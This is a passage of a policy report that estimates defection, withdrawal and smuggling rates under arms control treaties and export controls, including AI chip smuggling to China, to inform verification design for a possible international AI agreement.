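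| Way of ending | By the formal last act | By what first broke the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 1 of 9 (11%): Versailles | 3 of 9 (33%): Versailles, INF, CFE |
| Withdrawal | 5 of 9 (56%): naval treaties, ABM, INF, CFE, Open Skies | 2 of 9 (22%): naval treaties, ABM |
| Expiry | 3 of 9 (33%): SALT I, START, New START | 3 of 9 (33%): SALT I, START, New START |
| Disputed | none | 1 of 9 (11%): Open Skies |

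Withdrawal looks like the main danger in the middle column but no worse than cheating in the last. I trust the last column more for estimating defection, because by the time of the INF and CFE withdrawals, Russia had already stopped complying with those treaties. The middle column is better for judging how long the legal restraint lasts. With only nine cases, neither column is precise, and the 95% interval for the 56% runs from about 21% to 86%.

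The share of treaties that ended by withdrawal also depends on which ones I count. I left out agreements that required the great powers to give up little they wanted, such as the Outer Space Treaty, the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the 1963 and 1974 limits on nuclear tests, and the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches. Neither Washington nor Moscow has left any of these five. Adding them would cut the share from 56% to 36%. I also left out the Moscow Treaty of 2002, a less detailed agreement on long-range warheads that New START replaced.

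The nine treaties were in force between the rivals for about 174 years in total, or 19 years each on average. Five withdrawals in 174 treaty-years is a rate of 2.9% a year, which compounds to a 44% chance of withdrawal from a given treaty within 20 years.

The rates for individual countries are more useful. The Soviet Union and then Russia belonged to seven of the treaties, for about 147 party-years, and broke a central rule of three, if Krasnoyarsk and the CFE suspension both count. That is 2.0% a year. The United States belonged to eight, for about 159 party-years. It broke no central limit of any of them, as far as is known, but it withdrew from three, or 1.9% a year. American withdrawals were therefore nearly as frequent as Soviet and Russian breaches, and a model that counts only cheating would make the United States look almost perfectly reliable. All three American withdrawals came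 after 2000, a period that covers only about 86 of its party-years. The rate for that period is 3.5% a year, though starting the count just before the first withdrawal pushes it up.

At 2% a year, each party has about a one-in-three chance of defecting or leaving within 20 years. If two such parties acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 55%. The 2% rate is about 40 times the annual rate for an average member of the nuclear, biological or chemical treaties. Much of that gap is surely real, but part of it is an artefact, because I counted lawful exits for great powers and most members of the big treaties had no weapons programme to begin with.

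China and the United States would matter most in an AI agreement, but China belonged to none of the nine treaties. When the first Trump administration invited it into nuclear arms talks, it declined, saying that its arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Any estimate of how likely China is to cheat or withdraw therefore has to use the American and Russian rate or rely on China's behavior in the larger treaties, where it has faced far fewer demands.

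## Export controls: defection by governments and leakage through firms

Missiles and warheads belong to governments, so governments themselves committed nearly all breaches of the great-power treaties. But private firms design, make and sell AI chips, and an agreement restricting those chips could fail even if every government complied. The best evidence on such failures comes from export controls.

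Most export controls on sensitive technology rest on supplier agreements, in which a few dozen governments whose firms make the goods agree on a list of items and on conditions for selling them. Each government writes the list into its own law, and a company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own authorities for a licence. No inspectors check whether those authorities apply the list honestly. The agreements are usually not treaties, so a government that approves a sale against the agreed conditions breaks a political promise but not international law.

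| Arrangement | Years | Members | Goods | Check on a member's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) | 1950–1994 | 17 at the end | Arms, nuclear items and advanced industrial goods bound for communist countries | Any member could veto an exception |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since the mid-1970s | 48 | Nuclear material, equipment and related goods | Members consult before making a sale that another has refused |
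| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | The same |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses | None |

CoCom was the strictest of the four. It had no treaty, but its members shared an enemy and depended on the United States for their defence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The U.S. State Department writes that the Missile Technology Control Regime imposes no legal obligations and has "no Regime-wide compliance or verification provisions". The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom and admitted Russia, one of CoCom's former targets. Its members meet each year to agree on control lists, and every decision needs consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies*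 (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates since it invaded Ukraine, and that other members have set up controls outside the arrangement. The other members have no formal way to expel Russia without its consent.

Governments have sometimes broken their export control commitments. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to an Indian nuclear power station over the objections of most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, claiming a safety exception. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by a contract made before it joined the group in 2004. Several members doubted this. If both cases count as defections, two of the group's 48 members, or 4%, have defected in about fifty years. This figure is unreliable because nobody rules on breaches and members can change the rules for a friend, as in 2008, when the group exempted India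 from its main condition of supply at Washington's request.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that ran them. CoCom's list barred the sale of such machines to communist countries, and both companies misled their own governments about what the equipment could do. The machines began arriving at a Leningrad shipyard in late 1982, and Toshiba Machine sold four smaller ones in 1984.

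The committee's own procedures did not detect the sale. Hitori Kumagai, who had worked on it in Moscow for a Japanese trading company, fell out with his employer and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported that nothing was wrong. The Americans kept pressing, and in spring 1987 Japanese police searched the company and arrested two executives. The tip took three years to arrive, and the Japanese government took more than a year to confirm it.

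The political reaction was much harsher than the legal one. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000, for its part in a deal worth some $17 million, and gave the executives suspended sentences. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan lengthened its prison terms and hired more licensing staff, and Norway closed the trading arm.

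American officials said that the machines had let the Soviet navy cut quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. They probably overstated how much this one sale mattered. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and a spy ring in the US Navy had already told Moscow how easily the Americans were tracking them. The sale came to light because one man had a grudge, and Norwegian police found that firms in several other CoCom countries had also been selling the Soviet Union comparable machine tools since the 1970s.

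The sale counts as leakage under the definitions used here, because no evidence showed that the Japanese or Norwegian government had approved it. But the Norwegian government owned Kongsberg, so a suspicious rival could have called it a Norwegian defection.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs home and built Pakistan's enrichment plant, largely with parts from European firms. From about 1987 he and his suppliers sold the technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the most ambitious order, for a complete plant with some 10,000 centrifuges, and also received drawings for a warhead.

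It is hard to say who broke which rules. Iran and Libya broke their safeguards agreements. Traders and engineers in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and elsewhere broke export laws or were accused of doing so. A Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts seems to have broken no law, because Malaysia had none covering such exports. Pakistan had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its government would have broken no promise under either even if it had ordered every sale. President Pervez Musharraf said Khan had acted without authority, but many outside analysts doubt this, particularly in the case of North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan at the time.

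American and British intelligence penetrated Khan's network around 2000, about 13 years after its first sale to Iran, and then watched it instead of closing it. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he spent about five years under house arrest. Few of his partners served long sentences.

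The scandal did change the law. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to maintain export controls and to criminalise the trade in weapons of mass destruction by private persons. Malaysia passed an export control act in 2010.

Khan's customers included three of the five governments with secret weapons programmes in the nuclear count, so leakage and defection were not independent. A government that wants to cheat has a strong reason to buy from smugglers, and Libya could hardly have tried to enrich uranium without one. Anyone who multiplies the chance of defection by the chance that the defector finds the equipment should set the second chance much higher for a party that has decided to cheat.

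### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rule a year later to cover chips that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had designed to fall just under the limit. China never accepted these controls, so when a Chinese company obtains a banned chip, it is leakage under American law and not defection from an agreement. Reselling the chip inside China is legal there.

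Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China have grown quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used reported cases, online listings and sellers' claims to set a range for each uncertain quantity, then simulated many possible totals. It estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired for training AI models that year, with a median of 10%.

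The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this for exaggeration and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

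| Estimate | Period | Median or best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent, because Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversions, one against people linked to the server maker Super Micro and one concerning the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Both were still allegations when Epoch published its estimate. Epoch based its assumption that a quarter of diversion comes to light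 on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range for that share runs from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics are a rough independent check on the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the estimated scale, though customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips (The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). The number smuggled still has to be estimated with models.

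Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by counting the work they do. The chip count includes computing power that Chinese firms rent from Western cloud companies, and the smuggled share of that count is closer to a quarter.

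What counts as leakage depends on what the rule bans. Until November 2026 the American controls restricted where a chip went but mostly not who used it, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train a model. Smuggling estimates leave out this kind of training, but an agreement that capped training runs would have to count it.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

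By late 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, in a scheme they say began around October 2023. Detection took at most about two and a half years, similar to the wait for the Toshiba letter. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the company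 is not a defendant.

The other cases are smaller. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts a Texas case at $160 million and describes a Florida case in which the defendants exported 400 older Nvidia chips and received $3.9 million. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Officials announced no charges when they disclosed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. One of its affiliates declared $4.6 billion of imports, and people familiar with the trade say many of the chips went on to China, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

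Even on a generous count, the charged cases account for only part of the estimated flow. The Super Micro indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, and three smaller cases bring the total to about $974 million. At Epoch's conversion of roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that is about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of Epoch's median estimate. Counting the full $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case instead of $510 million raises the share to about 25%. Enforcement was also underfunded for the size of the trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals, more than twice what the Bureau of Industry and Security spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

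### When Washington loosened its own rules

The rules changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and lifted the restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, and the government took 25% of the proceeds. On 19 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, adding licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and limiting the remote sale of computing power to Chinese firms.

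Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, Washington licensed more computing power in six months than smugglers had probably moved in three years. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Beijing has reportedly hesitated to let its firms buy them (China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026)). Still, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the new rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026 (IFP 2026).

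The United States had not promised any other country that it would keep these chips from China, so the reversals were lawful and not a defection. But they resemble the American exits from arms treaties. A model of an AI agreement that treated smuggling as the only risk on the American side would miss the risk that the government reverses its policy again.

### Why there is no rate, and what to measure instead

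The earlier rates in this report are per party or party-year, but leakage through firms has no such denominator. Thousands of firms and brokers handle the chips, each could break the law many times a year, and successful attempts leave no record. The count of seventeen defendants therefore cannot be turned into a rate. A country-level rate would not measure leakage either, because firms in Japan broke the CoCom rules while their government was keeping them.

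The estimated share of chips that leak depends heavily on which total they are compared with. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 leaked H100-equivalents is about a third of China's stock but only about 3% of the world's. The 3% is more useful for judging how well the controls hold at the border, and the third is more useful for assessing Chinese AI. For an AI agreement, the relevant figure is the leaked share of a potential defector's stock.

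Delay is closer to what an agreement is for. Suppose that the computing power a country can get doubles every year, and that smuggling supplies a share L of what it has. Without smuggling, the country would have only 1 − L of its present stock, and it would take log₂(1/(1 − L)) years to grow back to the present level. That is how much delay the smuggling has cancelled. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, which gives:

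| Epoch's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's stock | Delay cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 19% | About 4 months |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% | About 8 months |
| High end | 1.6 million | 57% | About 15 months |

The calculation assumes yearly doubling, and a ten-month doubling time would reduce each figure by a sixth. It also treats all chips as equally useful wherever they are. A hundred thousand chips scattered among small resellers would be less useful to a laboratory than the same number in one building, so the true loss of delay for the largest training runs is probably smaller than calculated.

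### Do leaky controls work?

One argument that export controls have slowed China is that its share of AI chips has fallen. Before the rules took full effect, Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted countries accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre sales. China's stock of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, is only about 8% of the world's total. If Chinese buyers had kept even a fifth, they would have had about 4.4 million by the end of 2025. Assuming the stock doubles every year, they are some 15 months behind where they would have been, and without smuggling the gap would be about 22 months. On this estimate, smuggling undid about a third of the delay. The comparison is crude because nobody knows what Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, but only a very different assumption about that would bring the delay near zero.

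Smuggled chips also resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. CNAS notes that, of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 whose hardware is public, only two used Chinese chips. Chinese laboratories paid the premium because domestic chips were worse or unavailable.

Before he told the Senate about smuggling, Huang was the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it wrong. Huawei, which Washington has restricted since 2019, now sells AI chips as a domestic alternative to Nvidia's (Frank 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). When the United States allowed the H20 again in 2025, China restricted its import, which suggests that the Chinese government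 did not expect to stay dependent on American chips. Similarly, after 1999, strict American controls on satellites led European manufacturers to design ones without American parts.

It is doubtful how much of this the controls caused. Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry heavily in 2014, eight years before the first broad restrictions, so the controls made an existing policy more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, which slows China's efforts to replace foreign chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged Huawei's planned output for 2025 too small, too scattered among developers and too prone to defects to train frontier models. Chinese chips still use more power and cost more for the same work, according to The Straits Times.

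Both sides can be right over different periods, because controls that delay a country by 15 months today can also push it to build factories that make the next round of controls useless. Nobody has yet measured the second effect. An AI agreement that included China would face this problem mainly with countries outside it. If one of them built its own chips because it was refused them, the refusal would have delayed it by some months, but the agreement's members would later have to deal with another capable country that had made no commitments.

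## Correcting for cheating that was never found

Governments that cheat successfully leave little trace in compliance statistics. A list of Biological Weapons Convention violators drawn up in 1990 would have missed South Africa, whose secret programme was then nine years old. A list drawn up in early 2003 that relied on US government claims would have included Iraq, which by then had no biological weapons.

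One equation corrects for both errors, provided the estimator can guess how common each of them is. Let v be the true share of parties that have violated a treaty, d the chance that somebody has found a given violator by now, and f the chance that somebody has wrongly accused a party that complied. The observed share of accused parties, o, is then the violators who were found plus the innocents who were accused:

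o = v·d + (1 − v)·f

Solving for the true share gives:

v = (o − f) / (d − f)

Suppose that 4 of a treaty's 180 parties have been accused of violations, so that o is 2.2%, close to the observed shares for the nuclear and biological treaties. If half of all violators have been detected and one complier in 200 is falsely accused, then v = (0.0222 − 0.005) / (0.5 − 0.005), or about 3.5%, which is about six parties. Six violators would produce roughly three accusations and the 174 compliers roughly one, for a total of four. About three violators would therefore remain undetected, and one of the four accused parties would probably be innocent.

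The result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that a violator has been found (d) | No false accusations | f = 0.5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% (4 parties) | 1.9% (3) | 1.4% (2) |
| 75% | 3.0% (5) | 2.3% (4) | 1.7% (3) |
| 50% | 4.4% (8) | 3.5% (6) | 2.5% (4) |
| 25% | 8.9% (16) | 7.0% (13) | 5.1% (9) |
| 10% | 22% (40) | 18% (33) | 14% (24) |

If f were as high as 2.2%, the formula would give zero, because false charges alone could account for all four accusations. Four cases is also a small sample, so with d at 50% and f at 0.5%, the 95% interval for the true share runs from almost zero to about 10%.

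Neither d nor f can be calculated from a list of violators. The guess of 0.5% for f is easier to defend, since it amounts to about one innocent party accused over the life of a treaty with 180 members. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was falsely accused in 2003. There is one official figure for d. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared nuclear plant. No comparable figure exists for secret plants, which the agency finds mainly through tips from national intelligence services.

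The chance of discovery also differs between governments. A great power can hide things better than Libya could, but its rivals watch it much more closely. In any list that Washington compiles, d for American violations is close to zero.

### How long discovery takes

An undiscovered violator may still be found later, so d grows with time. Suppose that hidden violations are found at a constant annual rate and that discovery takes 15 years on average. The chance that a violation has been found within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/15), which is 18% after three years, 49% after ten and 74% after twenty.

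The same assumption gives d, the share of violations found by now, for a whole treaty. If violations began at a steady rate over the T years since the treaty took effect, d is 1 − (15/T)(1 − e^(−T/15)), which is 71% for a treaty 50 years old, 45% at 20 years and 15% at five. A single well-founded accusation under a five-year-old agreement would then imply six or seven violators in total.

Whether 15 years is a sensible average depends on the cases included. The table lists twelve for which the public record gives a usable start date. It leaves out Iraq's nuclear programme and Syria's reactor because the record shows only that work on them had begun by a certain date.

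| Case | Violation began | Outsiders had good evidence | Detection lag | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | 1992 | 1992 | Under 1 year | Inspectors |
| Syria's chemical declaration | October 2013 | 2014 | About 1 year | Inspectors |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | 1 to 2 years | American satellite |
| South Korea's laser enrichment | 2000 | August 2004 | About 4 years | South Korea reported it |
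| Iraq's biological weapons | 1991 | July 1995 | About 4 years | Inspectors |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008 (first flight) | 2013 | About 5 years | American intelligence |
| Romania's plutonium work | December 1985 | May 1992 | 6 to 7 years | A new government |
| Libya's hidden chemical stock | 2004 | 2011 | About 7 years | A new government |
| Libya's uranium enrichment | 1993 at the latest | December 2003 | At least 10 years | Western intelligence, then Libya |
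| South Africa's Project Coast | 1981 | 1994 | About 13 years | American and British governments |
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | 1989 | About 14 years | A defector |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | About 1987 | 2002 | About 15 years | Public reports |

Several of these dates are debatable. The lag for the Russian missile is longer if measured from the start of development, and the lags for Libya's enrichment and the Soviet biological programme are shorter if measured only to the first suspicions.

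The average lag in the table is about seven years, less than half the assumed 15. But the table includes only violations that somebody found, and those still hidden have the longest lags, so leaving them out lowers the average considerably. If every violation had begun 20 years ago and the true average lag were 15 years, outsiders would have found 74% of them by now, with an average lag of just under eight years. The table is therefore compatible with a true average of 15 years, though ten would fit about as well.

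Inspectors had access to eight of the twelve countries at the time of the violation, but they were the first to expose it in only three. They deserve some of the credit in South Korea's case, because its new Additional Protocol prompted the disclosure. Nuclear inspectors had no mandate to search for undeclared sites for most of this period, so the ratio probably understates what they could do now.

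The rate of discovery isn't constant either. Romania's work and Libya's chemical stock were discovered because their governments fell. Anyone who applies these lags to the United States and China is in effect assuming that they will have similar upheavals at a similar rate.

### When the deadline is a few months

Some of these lags did little harm, because the weapons took even longer to build. Libya had bought centrifuges for a decade and was still nowhere near a bomb when it gave up. Baker writes that IAEA inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. Critics say that enrichment is now too fast for these intervals.

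A training run can be over in months, and a finished model can be copied. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, draws the consequence in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026): a system that detects a banned run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The chance of a timely discovery, under the same constant-rate assumption, looks like this:

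| Average detection lag | Found within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 7 years (the average of the twelve cases) | 4% | 13% | 35% |
| 2 years | 12% | 39% | 78% |
| 6 months | 39% | 86% | Over 99% |

To have a 90% chance of finding a secret run within three months, inspectors would need an average detection lag of about 40 days. Only North Korea's false declaration was discovered nearly that quickly, and it was a discrepancy in paperwork that inspectors were already there to check.

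The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI. Daley points out that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is complete. A biological weapons laboratory needs far less. If a country's large clusters are in monitored facilities, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires, a banned run there would resemble a diversion from a declared nuclear plant. According to Baker, no state has ever tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The long lags in the table come mostly from sites that inspectors did not know about, and a hidden cluster would be another such site. Daley also warns that a government could split a run among several firms or countries, or use better algorithms to train a dangerous model within the permitted amount of computation.

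He would therefore have monitors collect evidence during training and have the parties agree in advance on a rapid procedure for challenges. But closer monitoring also reveals more about a rival's laboratories, so governments may refuse the access that would shorten the lag. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind for which inspections were essential.

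### What "no known failure" can prove

Baker reviewed how often verification has missed serious cheating under three groups of nuclear treaties, which are those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the test bans. He finds that the strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure, and that these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The systems are IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections and data exchanges of the INF, START and New START treaties, and the test-ban organisation's worldwide sensor network.

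Ordinary safeguards without the protocol were weaker and did worse. They missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as Yugoslav weapons research and South Korean purchases abroad. None of these programmes had produced a weapon by the time it was discovered or abandoned.

The strong verification systems have rarely been tested. Baker himself calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested". Its one serious test was in Iran, where inspectors used the access it gave them to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Even without such a dispute, the agency works slowly. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol.

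Under the INF, START and New START treaties, the only charge of secret and serious cheating concerns the 9M729 missile. Earlier treaties that relied mainly on satellites drew several charges, including the one over Krasnoyarsk. Baker tentatively concludes from the missile case that American monitoring was adequate. That seems generous, because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and American officials did not raise the missile with Moscow until five years after its first flight. A stricter reading would be that monitoring was too slow, or that the case did not test the inspection system at all.

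A clean record in n trials puts a limit on how unreliable a system can be. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n for large n. The bound is 95% after one trial, 63% after three and 26% after ten. It takes 59 trials without a failure to bring it down to 5%.

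The trials here are attempts at cheating, because a state that never tried to cheat did not test the system. With one known attempt, in Iran, the bound is 95%. Using all 132 states under the protocol as n would wrongly give a bound of 2%. Most known attempts are also known only because somebody detected them, so a system that missed half of all cheating could still have a perfect known record.

North Korea's six nuclear tests avoid that problem. The government announced them, so their number doesn't depend on what the sensors picked up, and the network detected all six. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025), issued in October by the head of the test-ban organisation, mentions the declared tests and says that the network "can and will detect" any nuclear test explosion anywhere. But six detections in six tests are still consistent with a failure rate of up to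 39%, and North Korea wanted the world to notice its tests, so the network may do worse against hidden ones. Floyd was more cautious in his statement of 6 February 2026, which said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

The record supports a stronger conclusion about cheating that succeeded. No party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has acquired nuclear weapons while it remained a member. If each of the roughly 185 non-nuclear parties is a trial, zero successes gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a party cheats and succeeds over the whole life of the treaty. North Korea left first, so it doesn't count here, though it would in any estimate of defection. Baker argues that successes seldom stay secret, since a bomb deters nobody who doesn't know about it, but he notes that Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. A government that had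 secretly trained a banned AI model might have little reason to announce it, so a clean record under an AI agreement would be weaker evidence that nobody had cheated successfully.

### Accusations that were wrong

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with fungal toxins. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that made villagers ill, and an American university laboratory had found toxins in a few samples. Other laboratories, including a US Army one, could not confirm the finding. Matthew Meselson, who had wrongly believed the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and several colleagues showed that the yellow spots were largely pollen and matched the droppings that Asian honeybees release in mass flights. The US government has never withdrawn the charge,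 and a few former officials still defend it, but most scientists who have studied the samples accept that the spots were bee droppings.

Yellow rain is harder to enter in the formula than it looks. The evidence against the Soviet Union was bad, but it was in fact violating the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, so the accusation adds nothing to f. The false positives are Laos and Vietnam, which Washington accused of carrying out the attacks.

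The American suspicion that Soviet underground tests exceeded 150 kilotons had a physical cause. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the magnitude of its shock, and American analysts had calibrated their conversion largely on tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better, so an explosion of the same size registers a higher magnitude there. As an illustration, if magnitude rose by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield and the Soviet rock added 0.3, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 380. Government scientists knew about the effect but disagreed about its size. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site with its own instruments, and the argument faded.

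By then the accusations against the Soviet Union had done some damage. During the Reagan years the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stuck in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon puts it in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* The treaty dates from 1974 but did not take effect until 1990. In the meantime, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP.

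Iraq is the case with the worst consequences. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments claimed it had kept chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. UN inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no such stocks in several hundred inspections. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. The American-led team that then searched the country reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991. Much of the claim about biological weapons had come from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, who later admitted he had made up his story.

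Iraq had lied to inspectors from 1991 to 1995, which made the later charge easy to believe. So f is higher for governments with a record of cheating, and probably for those the accuser already sees as enemies. Under an AI agreement led by the United States and China, each would be judging its main rival. If a rival has a 10% chance of cheating, its cheating is found half the time, and an honest rival has a 5% chance of being falsely accused, then an accusation would be right only about 53% of the time (0.05 out of 0.095). In the treaty with 180 parties, where f was a tenth as large, the figure was about 78%, even though cheating was much rarer.

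### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

The American charge that China conducted a secret nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, is hard to assess because it is plausible both that monitoring missed a real test and that the accusation is false. When Thomas DiNanno made the charge in February 2026, he said China had used decoupling, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). Decoupling means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

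According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN in Vienna, defended China by citing Floyd's reply that the network had found no such event. But the reply is weak evidence. The Americans were describing an explosion muffled to far below 500 tonnes, and the network would probably have reported nothing suspicious whether or not such a test took place.

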